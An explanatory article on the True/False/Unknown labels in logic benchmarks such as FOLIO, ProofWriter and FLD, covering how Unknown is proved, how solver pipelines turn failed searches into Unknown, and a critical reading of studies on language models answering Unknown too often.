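# "Unknown" as a logical verdict and "Unknown" as a model's abstention

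## What True, False and Unknown mean in a logic benchmark

A logic benchmark is a collection of test items, each with a few given statements, called the *premises* (S), and one statement to judge against them, called the *conclusion* or "hypothesis" (H). Researchers use such benchmarks to measure how well a language model reasons from the given text, apart from what it has learned about the world. In the three-way form, the model answers True, False or Unknown, and a scoring program compares the answer with a label that the benchmark's makers fixed in advance.

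Take an item with these premises:

- Every nurse on the ward is trained in CPR.
- Maria is a nurse on the ward.
- Tom is trained in CPR.

The conclusion "Maria is trained in CPR" has the label True, and "Maria is not trained in CPR" has the label False. "Tom is a nurse on the ward" has the label Unknown because the rule lets us infer that a nurse has the training, but not that someone with the training is a nurse. Tom may be a nurse, or he may be a porter who took a course.

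### The three labels

The exact definitions use the idea of a situation, meaning any way things could be that makes each statement in the item either true or false. S *entails* H if H is true in every situation in which S is true; logicians write this S ⊨ H. S *refutes* H if S entails the negation of H, written S ⊨ ¬H. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, state the labels in these terms:

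- True: S ⊨ H
- False: S ⊨ ¬H
- Unknown: neither S ⊨ H nor S ⊨ ¬H

False is a stronger label than "does not follow" because it requires the premises to rule the statement out. The premises neither imply nor rule out that Tom is a nurse on the ward, so the label is Unknown. Items labelled True or False are *settled*, and those labelled Unknown are *unsettled*.

An *Unknown verdict* is the claim that the premises leave H unsettled, meaning that they fit one situation in which H is true and another in which H is false. In Tom's case, he works on the ward as a nurse in one situation and is the porter in the other. The porter situation is a *countermodel*, a proof that the premises do not entail the conclusion. Because the claim is about the premises, its truth does not depend on how sure the person or program making it is. An Unknown verdict on "Maria is trained in CPR" is a mistake because the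 premises settle that statement. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026), which describes a three-way benchmark for a symbolic reasoning system, says that the third label "is not a fallback category".

True, False and Unknown closely resemble the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral in natural language inference, the older task of judging how one sentence bears on another. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines neutral as the case where, given a true premise, the hypothesis could be true or false and the context does not allow a specific judgement.

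Under these definitions, the labels do not depend on whether the premises are true. If the hospital has let its training lapse and no nurse on the ward can do CPR, "Maria is trained in CPR" is false in fact but still labeled True, because it holds in every situation that fits the premises. In an example from *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023), the premises "the Earth revolves around the sun" and "if the Earth revolves around the sun, it does not have seasons" validly imply that the Earth does not have seasons.

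A statement that hardly anyone doubts can also be labelled Unknown, as "Paris is the capital of France" is against the three premises about the ward. The label neither expresses nor requires any doubt about whether H is true in the world. The field's vocabulary can be confusing here. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, a follow-up paper by Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), describes reasoning with "unknown facts", such as facts about a made-up "Foo star". Nobody could look up whether such statements are true, but a conclusion about the Foo star can still have the label True.

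### Open and closed worlds

Whether an item can be Unknown depends on how one treats statements that cannot be derived from the premises. Under the *open-world assumption*, such a statement may still be true, while under the *closed-world assumption* it is false. A traveller who finds no 9:15 to Leeds in a railway timetable makes the closed-world assumption and concludes that no such train runs.

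Under the closed-world assumption, the labels in the ward example change. "Tom is a nurse on the ward" is False because it cannot be derived, and "Tom is not a nurse on the ward" is therefore True. Any plain fact of this kind is either derivable or not, so True and False cover every case and no third label is needed.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents a corrected closed-world version and an open-world version of RuleTaker, an earlier collection whose items were labelled only True or False under a closed world. When neither the queried statement nor its negation has a proof, the closed-world answer is False for a positive statement and True for a negated one, while the open-world answer is Unknown for both.

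A closed world also allows further inferences from the failure to derive something, a practice called *negation as failure*. Suppose we add the rule "Anyone who is not a nurse on the ward must sign in at the desk" to the ward example. In a closed world Tom counts as not being a nurse there, so "Tom must sign in" is True. If we then add the premise that Tom is a nurse on the ward, the statement can no longer be derived and its label changes to False. In an open world, new premises can settle an unsettled statement, but they cannot change True to False, because a conclusion that some premises entail is still entailed when others are added. An open-world "True" is in this respect safer than a closed-world one, but the premises leave many statements unsettled.

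### FOLIO, ProofWriter and FLD

Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022), a group centred on Yale University, built *FOLIO* by having students and researchers with training in logic write short stories in natural English, some starting from random Wikipedia pages and some from templates of chained syllogisms. *FOLIO* has 487 sets of premises and 1,430 conclusions, each conclusion labelled True, False or Unknown. Every sentence comes with a formula in first-order logic, the standard notation for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", so that a program can check the labels.

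ProofWriter comes from the Allen Institute for AI. A program generated its items in simple templated English ("If someone is blue then they are kind"). Each of its two versions has five main datasets of about 100,000 questions, which differ in how many reasoning steps the answers need. In the open-world version, the answers are split equally among True, False and Unknown.

FLD (Formal Logic Deduction) comes from Morishita's group at Hitachi and is both a dataset and a generator of items. The generator builds a proof from basic rules of logic and then fills the slots with random content, so an item may depend on whether a hamburger runs. Each corpus in the 2023 paper has 30,000 training examples, and the answers are "proved", "disproved" and "unknown".

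Papers use different names for the third label. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which uses items from FOLIO and ProofWriter, calls it "Uncertain", as does *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*. The word is a poor choice because it suggests a state of mind, but where the authors define it as insufficient information to derive either the statement or its negation, it means an Unknown verdict.

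A conclusion that the premises leave open can easily look settled, as an item from FOLIO shows. Its premises include that a moth is not a butterfly, that butterflies have thin antennae, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The conclusion is that *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae. The label is Unknown because the premises don't rule out moths having thin antennae too, but GPT-4 answered True.

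FOLIO and FLD treat world knowledge in opposite ways. FLD uses random content so that world knowledge never helps. FOLIO uses stories that are meant to be plausible, so a model may answer from memory, and Han and colleagues found that about 5% of the wrong GPT-4 outputs they examined came from commonsense shortcuts. Writers also tend to leave out what everybody knows, for instance that if one place lies inside a second and the second inside a third, the first lies inside the third. Without that premise, a conclusion about location may be Unknown, however obvious it looks, so the annotators added such knowledge to the premises.

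### Inconsistent premises

The three labels exclude one another only if the premises are consistent, meaning that at least one situation makes them all true. If we add "Maria is not trained in CPR" to the ward example, no such situation remains. S then entails every H, because no situation makes S true and H false. The premises entail that Maria is trained, that she is not, and even that the ward has eleven beds. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Such an item meets the definitions of both True and False, but not that of Unknown, which requires that S entail neither H nor its negation. It resembles an unsettled item only in that a sensible reader would decline to pick True or False.

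Benchmark makers handle inconsistent premises in different ways. Huang and colleagues assume the premises are consistent, as is usual for curated data. LogicNLI, another synthetic benchmark, has a fourth label, "Paradox", which *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) describes as applying when both a sentence and its contrary follow from the premises. *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation* (2024) discards items that come out as both entailment and contradiction. It reports no inconsistent premises in a random sample of 1,000 items from e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, so this probably discards few items from that dataset.

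*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) instead counts the answer "Indeterminate" as correct when the premises conflict. The paper calls this an operational abstention label and denies that the conclusion is underdetermined in every formal logic. It adds that the prompt never tells the model to use the label for contradictions, so a model's answer may reflect how it reads the options as much as whether it noticed the conflict. Scores on these items should be reported separately from scores on ordinary unsettled items.

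Translating English into formulas by program can also introduce inconsistency. In *Prove What You Can*, an automated prover changed the labels of 378 items, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the formal premises contradicted one another, so anything could be proved from them. The prover tried the hypothesis before its negation, so it labelled all 41 True. The correct label was False for 28 of them and Uncertain for 13. Another 28 changed labels also rested on contradictory premises, but were correct because the right label happened to be True.

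### One output, three events

*Abstention* means declining to give any of the three verdicts because one cannot decide which is right. It concerns the answerer, whereas an Unknown verdict concerns the premises. Ordinary speech makes the same distinction between "I couldn't work it out" and "the documents don't settle it." A three-way benchmark usually has no separate option to abstain, so a model that cannot decide is likely to answer Unknown.

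A model can output Unknown in three ways, and the scoring program receives the same string each time. For "Tom is a nurse on the ward", the model may find that the premises allow both answers and give a correct Unknown verdict. For "Maria is trained in CPR", it may overlook that the rule applies to Maria, conclude that the premises leave the matter open, and give a mistaken Unknown verdict. If an item involves fifteen linked rules instead of one, the model may fail to follow them, reach no conclusion about the premises, and abstain.

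| What lies behind the output Unknown | Settled item (label True or False) | Unsettled item (label Unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict that the premises leave H open | Mistaken verdict, marked wrong | Correct verdict, marked correct |
| Abstention, because the model cannot decide | Marked wrong | Marked correct |

In the lower right cell, an abstention on an unsettled item earns full credit even though the model has established nothing about the premises. A program that always prints Unknown would score a third on open-world ProofWriter and about 27% on the FOLIO test set, where 61 of the 226 items are unsettled.

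On a settled item, the output Unknown is wrong whether it is a mistaken verdict or an abstention, and the score does not show which it was. A neutral name for this error, whatever its cause, is a *false Unknown*. (The opposite error, True or False on an unsettled item, is a *missed Unknown*.) Much of the literature uses names that imply a cause. Huang and colleagues use the term "epistemic Unknown" and explain it by uncertainty, instability or conservative behaviour in the model, but they count every settled item that receives the answer Unknown. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, offered "Unknown" as an extra option on 250 True and 250 False items from each of FLD and FOLIO, and defined the abstention rate as the share of items on which the model chose it. Both counts include mistaken verdicts as well as abstentions.

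Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 204 FOLIO items in logical notation, with one call per item and no written reasoning. Their reported percentages work out to 117 Unknown answers, of which 56 were false Unknowns on settled items. The other 61 were on unsettled items and made up nearly half of the model's 130 correct answers. Some of the 61 may be sound verdicts and some may be abstentions that happened to match the label, but the accuracy figure of 63.7% would be the same for any mixture of the two.

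## How the Unknown label is established

A single derivation from the premises S is enough to establish a True or False label. For True, the derivation ends in the conclusion H. For example, "Maria is trained in CPR" follows in one step from the rule about nurses and the fact that Maria is a nurse. For False, it ends in the negation of H. A derivation from S can't establish Unknown, because it shows what S implies, and Unknown means that S implies neither H nor its negation. Proving Unknown takes two situations that fit S. One in which H is true shows that S does not refute H, and one in which H is false, called a countermodel, shows that S does not entail H.

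### Building the two situations

Situations with two people are enough to establish the Unknown label for "Tom is a nurse on the ward". Let N be the set of nurses on the ward and C the set of people trained in CPR. The premises are that every member of N is in C, that Maria is in N, and that Tom is in C.

| | N (nurses on the ward) | C (trained in CPR) | "Tom is a nurse on the ward" |
|---|---|---|---|
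| First situation | Maria, Tom | Maria, Tom | true |
| Second situation | Maria | Maria, Tom | false |

In both rows, Maria is in N, Tom is in C, and everyone in N is also in C, so all three premises hold. The conclusion is true in one row and false in the other, which completes the proof.

The same attempt fails for "Maria is trained in CPR". The second situation would need Maria to be outside C, but she is in N, and everyone in N is in C. These two facts also prove the statement, so its label is True.

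A countermodel rules out True but not False, so it can't establish Unknown alone. The situation in which Tom is a porter, for example, would fit a False label just as well.

### Why a failed search is not enough

Most programs that answer three-way items search for proofs rather than situations. If such a program finds no proof of either H or not-H, that does not establish Unknown, because the search may have stopped too early. In full first-order logic, no time limit is long enough to rule this out.

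Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every entailment in first-order logic has a finite proof, so a program that lists all proofs in order of length will eventually find that proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every S and H, whether S entails H. If a program searches for a proof of H and a proof of not-H side by side, one search will end if the item is settled, but both can run forever if it is unsettled. After a year of searching on an unsettled item, the program's record looks the same as it would for a settled item with a very long proof.

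A program can also search for situations, trying every one with one object, then every one with two, and so on. For Tom, it will have found both situations by the time it has tried two objects. However, some consistent premises are true only in infinite situations. For example, suppose the premises say that every moment has an earlier moment, that a moment earlier than a second is also earlier than any third that the second is earlier than, and that no moment is earlier than itself. Under the last two premises, any finite list of moments would have a first one, which contradicts the first premise. The whole numbers, including negatives, satisfy all three, so a person can see that these premises leave open whether it rained at noon. A program that tries only finite situations will never establish this. A cleverer program could handle this example, but by Church and Turing's result, no program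 can handle every such case.

Benchmark stories about nurses or television shows are unlikely to require infinitely many objects. For them the practical problem is the time limit.

### What provers and solvers report

Prover9, an automated theorem prover that several of the systems below use, works by *resolution*. To test whether S entails H, it adds not-H to S and derives consequences, looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, no situation makes S true and H false, so S entails H. If it runs out of new consequences without finding one, there is a countermodel, a situation that makes S true and H false, because a complete resolution search finds a contradiction whenever one exists. If it runs out of time first, the test is inconclusive.

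A three-way label requires two such tests, one for S with not-H and one for S with H. Each test can show that the combination is possible, show that it is impossible, or stop early.

| S with not-H | S with H | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | True |
| Possible | Impossible | False |
| Possible | Possible | Unknown |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises are inconsistent |
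| Possible | Stopped early | False or Unknown |
| Stopped early | Possible | True or Unknown |
| Stopped early | Stopped early | Nothing |

A program that prints Unknown whenever it lacks a proof will print it for the last three rows as well as for the third.

People who build provers have long distinguished these outcomes. The SZS ontology, a vocabulary of result statuses that Geoff Sutcliffe maintains with the TPTP library of test problems, divides results into successes and non-successes. Theorem is a success, and so is CounterSatisfiable, which means that the axioms can be true while the conjecture is false. NoConsequence, also a success, means that the axioms are consistent with both the conjecture and its negation, and a pair of models can serve as evidence. NoConsequence is the Unknown verdict of a logic benchmark. Timeout and GaveUp are non-successes, which describe what happened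 to the program and leave the conjecture's status open.

The SMT-LIB standard does the same for another family of tools, SMT solvers such as Microsoft's Z3, which test whether a set of formulas can be true together. A solver may answer "sat" (they can), "unsat" (they cannot) or "unknown". After an "unknown", the user can ask for the reason, and the standard's possible replies include running out of memory and using an incomplete method. In a three-way benchmark, two answers of "sat", one for S with H and one for S with not-H, establish the label Unknown. Anyone connecting a solver to such a benchmark could easily confuse this label with the solver's own "unknown", which doesn't establish any label.

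### Pipelines that turn failure into Unknown

Systems that answer benchmark items often drop these distinctions. *LeanReasoner* (Jiang, Fonseca and Cohen, 2024) uses a language model to translate each story into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The question becomes two theorems, H and its negation. A second model proposes 64 proof steps for each goal, and Lean checks them. The search fails after three minutes or when no goals remain to explore. On an item labeled Unknown, the system is correct if it proves neither theorem.

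A proof may still exist when no goals remain, because the search tries only the steps that the second model proposes. A version of the system that translated every story but could prove nothing would still get all the unsettled items right. But an item counts as wrong, whatever its label, if the translation fails more than once or the system proves both theorems.

Jiang and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to write the Lean proofs itself. For unsettled items, they had no correct proof to show it, so they encouraged it to reason step by step until it got stuck. The result can look exactly like a failed attempt to prove a provable theorem.

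Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, had the same difficulty when they needed worked reasoning for ProofWriter items. They note that an Unknown answer has no clear reasoning trace, since reaching it means listing all possible facts, "possibly up to a certain depth". They removed the Unknown items. Their system labels a statement True if it matches something the system has derived and False otherwise, so a failed search results in False.

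A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), made "Unknown" an output again, with a different meaning. After each inference, a language model judges whether the question can now be answered. If the system has not halted after a set number of steps, it returns "Unknown", which the paper describes as letting the model say that it cannot answer. For ProofWriter, Creswell and Shanahan trained this judge to output "Unknown" after every intermediate step and True or False after the last one, so during reasoning the word means that the question is not answerable yet. Their ProofWriter questions have only True and False as correct answers, so a final "Unknown" can only be an abstention. If the same system ran on all three labels, it would earn credit on questions labelled "Unknown" by running out of steps.

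A prompt can also merge the two meanings of Unknown. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) use a FOLIO prompt that defines Uncertain in the usual way, but also tells the model to answer Uncertain if its reasoning reaches conflicting conclusions. Such a conflict means that either the model has made a mistake or the premises are inconsistent. Either way, the model hasn't shown that the premises leave the hypothesis undetermined.

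The prompt also allows the model to use each rule only once, to prevent loops, but some settled items need a rule twice. Suppose that A is inside B, B is inside C, and C is inside D, and the rule is that if X is inside Y and Y is inside Z, then X is inside Z. Proving that A is inside D takes one use of the rule to show that A is inside C and a second to show that A is inside D. A model that obeyed the instruction would answer Uncertain to "A is inside D", although the label is True.

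*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) also has a language model translate each item for a solver (Prover9 for FOLIO), but it treats failure differently. When the solver cannot run the translation, the language model reasons step by step in English (*chain of thought*) and gives its own answer. This keeps translation errors from automatically becoming Unknown, but it means that the verdicts come from two sources. GPT-4's first translations of the FOLIO items ran 79.9% of the time, so for the other fifth, any Unknown came from the language model, not the prover. Letting GPT-4 revise its formulas in response to error messages raised the share that ran to 85.8%. Accuracy on those items fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%, since an error message helps to repair a formula's grammar but gives little information about its meaning.

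*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) presents an image benchmark that tests whether models can tell if visual evidence supports a spatial claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. For each of its 2,500 Unknown items, the construction process is meant to record which decisive evidence is missing, one way of filling the gap that would make the claim true, and one that would make it false. A missing annotation alone does not make a claim Unknown, because other records may settle it. If the records place a chair left of a table and the table left of a lamp, the chair is left of the lamp even though no record states it. Items with invalid source records or failed consistency checks are "rejected rather than relabeled Unknown".

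One appendix passage in the paper counts 200 Unknown claims among the items that combine two facts, but another says there are none. The checks also vary by item type, and no single solver verifies every item. Still, a recorded pair of completions gives outsiders something to inspect, unlike a record of failed searches.

### What gets lost in translation

A prover can give a sound verdict on the wrong premises. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to translate FOLIO and ProofWriter items into formulas for Prover9, which returns True, False or Uncertain, or raises an error if a formula is malformed. The system generates ten translations of each item, discards the malformed ones rather than counting them as Uncertain, and takes a vote among the results from the rest. A translation that omits information can still be well formed, and it often adds a vote for Uncertain.

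In one example, the premises state that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation never states that Harry is a person. Prover9 returns Uncertain for "Harry gains knowledge", which is correct for the translated formulas because they allow a situation in which Harry is not a person, has read *Walden* and has gained no knowledge. In another example, the translation turns "Nazi German politician" into a single property, so the conclusion that the man was German no longer follows. A countermodel thus proves an Unknown label only for the premises as formalised. To apply the label to the English text, someone has to check that the countermodel also fits the English premises.

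This happens often enough to raise the share of Unknown answers. On 182 FOLIO items, GPT-4 with Prover9 answered Uncertain 57% of the time, against 41% for GPT-4 with chain of thought. Combined with the precision and accuracy that Olausson and colleagues report, those shares imply roughly 40 false Unknowns with the prover and roughly 25 with chain of thought. When the system with the prover answered True or False, it was correct 93% of the time, against 81% for chain of thought. Omitting a premise can turn True into Unknown, but it cannot produce a proof that the full premises would not support.

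### ProofWriter and the limits of forward rules

ProofWriter avoids the translation problem because a program generates both its English and its labels. It also avoids undecidability because its rule sets are finite and have no *function symbols*, which are expressions such as "the mother of" that build new objects out of old ones. The list of possible facts is therefore finite, whereas the rule "if someone is kind, their mother is kind" would yield new facts forever.

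A ProofWriter rule set that Creswell and colleagues reproduce covers three people (Anne, Bob and Erin) and seven attributes, which makes 21 simple statements, or 42 with their negations. An engine that keeps applying the rules therefore stops after at most 42 additions. If neither a statement nor its negation is on the final list, the rules cannot derive either. But if the engine stopped at a depth limit or got stuck in its search, a missing statement might still be derivable. Jiang and colleagues reran Logic-LM and found that Pyke, its solver for ProofWriter, struggled when several search paths were open and some could loop.

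When the facts and rules contain no negation, an exhaustive search for a simple statement is enough to establish the two situations. In the first, everything on the final list is true and everything else is false. Every rule holds, because a rule whose conditions were all true would have added its conclusion to the list. In the second, every statement is true, so all the facts and rules hold there too. Any statement the engine could not derive is false in the first situation and true in the second, so its label is Unknown.

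This argument fails when negation is allowed. The same rule set contains "All blue things are white" and "Erin is not white". If Erin were blue, she would be white, so she is not blue, and under the definitions "Erin is blue" has the label False. This inference is called *modus tollens*. An engine that applies rules only from condition to consequence cannot make it. No rule in the set has "not blue" as its consequence, so the engine would report Unknown.

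All the worked ProofWriter proofs in Creswell and colleagues' paper run in this forward direction. The ProofWriter model, which Tafjord and colleagues built alongside the dataset, also derives one implication at a time and adds it to the context. Where modus tollens matters, labels that rest on such proofs can differ from classical entailment, but only by marking a classically True or False item as Unknown.

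The results with Prover9, which does make such inferences, suggest that this is uncommon. GPT-4 with the prover matched the ProofWriter label on 98.3% of 360 items, 120 of them unsettled. Even if all of the roughly six mismatches fell on unsettled items, they would affect about 5% of the Unknown labels in the sample. This figure is an estimate, not a strict bound, because a translation that dropped the relevant premise could lead the prover to return Uncertain and hide a further mismatch.

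FOLIO items can depend on modus tollens. In an example from Pan and colleagues, Karen binge-watches any popular Netflix show, she downloads exactly the shows she binge-watches, and she does not download *Black Mirror*, which is on Netflix. The statement that *Black Mirror* is popular is therefore False, and their system labels it correctly. A model that had learned when to answer Unknown from forward rules alone would get this item wrong.

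### Wrong labels in FOLIO

A program can check FOLIO's labels using its formulas, but the formulas may not match the English. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 items in FOLIO's validation set, about 11%, and left them out of their tests. GPT-4 with the prover and GPT-4 with chain of thought both failed on 21 of the remaining 182 items. A closer look showed that 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or incorrectly specified. That second check covered only items that both methods got wrong, so there may be more flawed items among the other 161.

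Some of the ambiguity comes from which unstated facts a reader may assume. A strict logician would label "Harry gains knowledge" Unknown unless a premise stated that Harry is a person, while most readers would find this requirement absurd and answer True.

Many published scores include the flawed items. Pan and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all report results on 204 FOLIO items. Huang and colleagues also used 204 items and counted 56 false Unknowns from GPT-5.2. If those are the same 204 items, some of the 56 may be correct verdicts on mislabeled items.

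## Why models give Unknown too often, or too rarely

A language model that judges three-way items without a prover can answer Unknown on a settled item (a false Unknown) or answer True or False on an unsettled one (a missed Unknown). Published results show high rates of both errors, sometimes in the same model on the same items when the prompt is worded differently.

### Adding a third option

Ling, Tang and colleagues began a series of experiments on false Unknowns in *WAKENLLM* (2025), and the group rebuilt the study in 2026 as *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*. In the newer version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each answered 1,000 settled items, half from FLD and half from FOLIO, under two prompts. One prompt offered True and False, and the other added a third option, called "Unknown" for FLD and "Uncertain" for FOLIO. Both asked the model to write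 out its reasoning before answering.

Every item is settled, so the third option is always wrong. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. They chose it much more often on FLD (38.6% to 69.4%, depending on the model) than on FOLIO (15.4% to 22.2%). Some of the FOLIO answers may be correct verdicts on mislabelled items, but labelling errors probably do not explain the FLD answers, because a program produces FLD's labels.

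Ling and colleagues then varied the third option. Turning the three answers into letters (A, B, C) changed the rate by at most 6.3 points, and reordering them changed it by at most 4.1. Models gave "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" as their final answer about as often as "Unknown". They even gave "Triangular" and "Cerulean" (a shade of blue) nearly as often, with an average difference of 2.5 points. On four-choice exam questions, by contrast, adding "E. Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any of the four exams.

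When the researchers removed the Unknown option and repeated the items that the models had answered Unknown, the models answered 66.1% of them correctly. When the researchers asked the models why they had answered Unknown, they cited insufficient information in the item for 94.6% to 100% of these answers, and almost never that the item was too difficult for them.

Ling and colleagues conclude that many of the Unknowns are "abstention inflation". They argue that the model often has the answer, but a tendency acquired in training makes it choose Unknown at the last moment.

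The measurements may not apply to the public versions of the three models. A partner company provided access to copies on its own servers, and the authors report that these copies perform very differently from the public ones. They are still investigating why.

### What the third option means

Under the FLD prompt, the model must judge whether the hypothesis is "logically true, false, or undetermined given the facts", so Unknown is on its face a verdict that the facts leave the hypothesis open. A false Unknown is therefore a wrong answer about what follows from the premises, just as False would be on an item labelled True. Some of these answers may still be abstentions, but the experiment does not identify them.

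The "Cerulean" result fits this reading. The prompt still contains the question of whether the hypothesis is true, false or undetermined, and then lists True, False and Cerulean as the possible outputs, so a reader can easily work out that Cerulean means "undetermined". The substitution changes only the label and leaves its meaning in the instruction, which weakens Ling and colleagues' inference that the trigger is "structural, not semantic". The result for "I don't know" is more useful because the models used the phrase about as often as "Indeterminate", even though it is an abstention in ordinary speech. Its appearance in an output is therefore poor evidence that the model could not decide.

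The results on exam questions also suggest that most of the Unknowns were mistaken verdicts. The models rarely chose "Unknown" on these questions, where it can hardly be a verdict because one of the four original options is always correct. They chose it often on logic items, where it is a normal verdict. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two kinds of question differ in many ways besides the meaning of "Unknown".

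Models' explanations of their own answers are little help in finding out why they answered Unknown. A model that has mistakenly answered Unknown will choose "the given information is genuinely insufficient" over "too difficult", just as someone who overlooks an invoice and concludes that the accounts are incomplete will, if asked, blame the accounts. The model's earlier reasoning is also still in its context and usually ends by stating that the information is insufficient, so the model can answer by repeating that statement.

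One transcript in the paper shows such a verdict forming. The FOLIO premises include that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all employees are wage earners, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. Jack is a wage earner in either case, so he is human. If "either a human or a phone" rules out being both, he is not a phone, and the hypothesis is False.

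GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be a human without being a phone, so the premises do not entail the hypothesis, and answered Uncertain. It found a countermodel but never checked whether Jack could be an iPhone in another situation. Ling and colleagues say the countermodel refutes the hypothesis and treat the reasoning as a match for the label False, but the reasoning only rules out True. Uncertain would even be correct on a looser reading of "either ... or" that allows Jack to be both a human and a phone.

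### Could the models have answered?

The 66.1% figure is the main evidence that the models could have answered the items they called Unknown. The researchers got it by replaying the whole conversation and adding a message that told the model to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, stated that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", and required True or False.

This message reveals that the item is settled, which is what the model had got wrong. It also makes the task easier, because with three options a model must show that the premises rule out the hypothesis before it can answer False, while with two it only has to show that they do not entail it, so the countermodel about Jack is enough. The model also gets a second attempt with its first attempt in view.

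Models respond strongly to these hints. *WAKENLLM* told models that an earlier answer was wrong and then suggested a label. On settled FLD items, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 64 points depending on whether the suggested labels were all correct or all wrong.

Guessing also inflates the figure, since a coin toss gets half of all True/False items right. Let k be the share of items that the model can solve, and suppose it guesses on the rest:

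k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32.

Ling and colleagues make this calculation in an appendix and call 32% a strict lower bound. That holds only if the guesses are right at most half the time. If they are right 60% of the time, k falls to 15%. A model can easily beat 50% without solving anything. If more of the false Unknowns fall on False items than on True ones, a model that answers False whenever it finds no proof will get most of them right.

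The share, k, also varies widely, from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and dataset. The corresponding accuracies on the second attempt were 52.5% and 83.4%. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with the most Unknowns, had the lowest accuracy, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The drop in accuracy is similarly weak evidence. If the models had been guessing on the 34.5% of items that became Unknown, they would have got half of them right under the two-option prompt, and losing those correct answers would have lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points. If accuracy on the other items did not change overall, the models had been right on about 57% of the items they later called Unknown.

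Ling and colleagues cite GPT-5.4-nano on FLD as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty. It scored 61.9% with two options, then answered Unknown on 69.4% of the items when it had that option. But a model that solved 24% of the items and guessed on the other 76% would also score about 62%. If it answered Unknown instead of guessing, it would do so slightly more often than GPT-5.4-nano did. Their other example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on FLD, fits this explanation even better. Its two-option score of 78.4% is what a model would get by guessing on 43% of the items and solving the rest, and it answered Unknown on 42.4%. The matching totals don't prove that these were the same items, but neither result is evidence that the models could solve the items they marked Unknown.

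*WAKENLLM* reported recoveries as high as 68.5% and as low as 4.4%, using older models and a less strict procedure. The model was first told that its answer was wrong, and it got another try if its new answer was also wrong. Because only wrong answers led to another try, a model that had already tried Unknown and True had only False left. The paper also classified the causes of GPT-4o's errors. Most came from misreading the facts or failing to connect them, and "excessive caution", meaning an Unknown despite sufficient evidence, was nearly absent on FLD and FOLIO.

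The data show that offering Unknown as a third option greatly increases wrong answers on settled items, and that the models can answer some of those items correctly when told that an answer exists. On this second attempt, they beat guessing by a clear statistical margin in four of the six combinations. The data do not show that the models already had the answer when they wrote Unknown.

A transcript from FLD suggests how offering Unknown as an option might lead to wrong answers. The hypothesis is "Kendra is presidential", and one fact states that this holds if a certain greenbottle "is a thirstiness". With two options, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts and rules to prove the hypothesis. With Unknown as a third option, it looked for a fact directly stating that the greenbottle is a thirstiness, found none, and answered Unknown. A model that reaches a dead end under the two-option prompt has reason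 to keep looking, because one of the two answers must be correct, but when Unknown is available it can treat the dead end as grounds for answering Unknown. A proof-searching program makes the same mistake when it prints Unknown after a failed search.

### Reasoning traces and layers

Ling and colleagues tested whether the models' written reasoning contained the right answer before the final output. They used a classifier to label the reasoning as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither. Across all settled items, the classifier failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of cases under the two-option prompt and 37.0% under the three-option prompt. This increase is much smaller than the fall in accuracy, and the researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning changes less than the final answer does.

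Of the traces that ended in Unknown, 40.6% lean towards the correct answer, 37.4% towards the opposite one, and 22.1% towards neither. Among those that lean either way, 52.0% lean towards the correct answer, which is compatible with an even split. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim that an answer can be recovered from every Unknown.

The share of traces leaning towards neither is probably too low, because the classifier labels a long trace by its most strongly leaning passage and ignores neutral ones. For example, it counted the reasoning about Jack as contradicting the hypothesis, although the model had argued only that the hypothesis did not follow.

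A further experiment examined the internal states of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* converts the internal state at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The model gave a one-word answer without written reasoning. When the prompt offered UNKNOWN as well as PROVED and DISPROVED, the probability of UNKNOWN rose sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. The rise at the final layer, on a logarithmic scale, was 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the base model, which has no such tuning, and 0.6 in a version trained by reinforcement learning.

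Ling and colleagues interpret the late rise as an override of an answer formed earlier. But only one of the two prompts listed UNKNOWN as a possible answer, and listing any word this way should make it more probable. At the final layer of the instruction-tuned version, items that the model called Unknown differed by only 1.0 from items that it got wrong, so most of the rise has little to do with which items end up as Unknown. The researchers also did not look for a True or False answer in the middle layers. They infer that one was there and describe a direct test as the next step.

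### Training, size and difficulty

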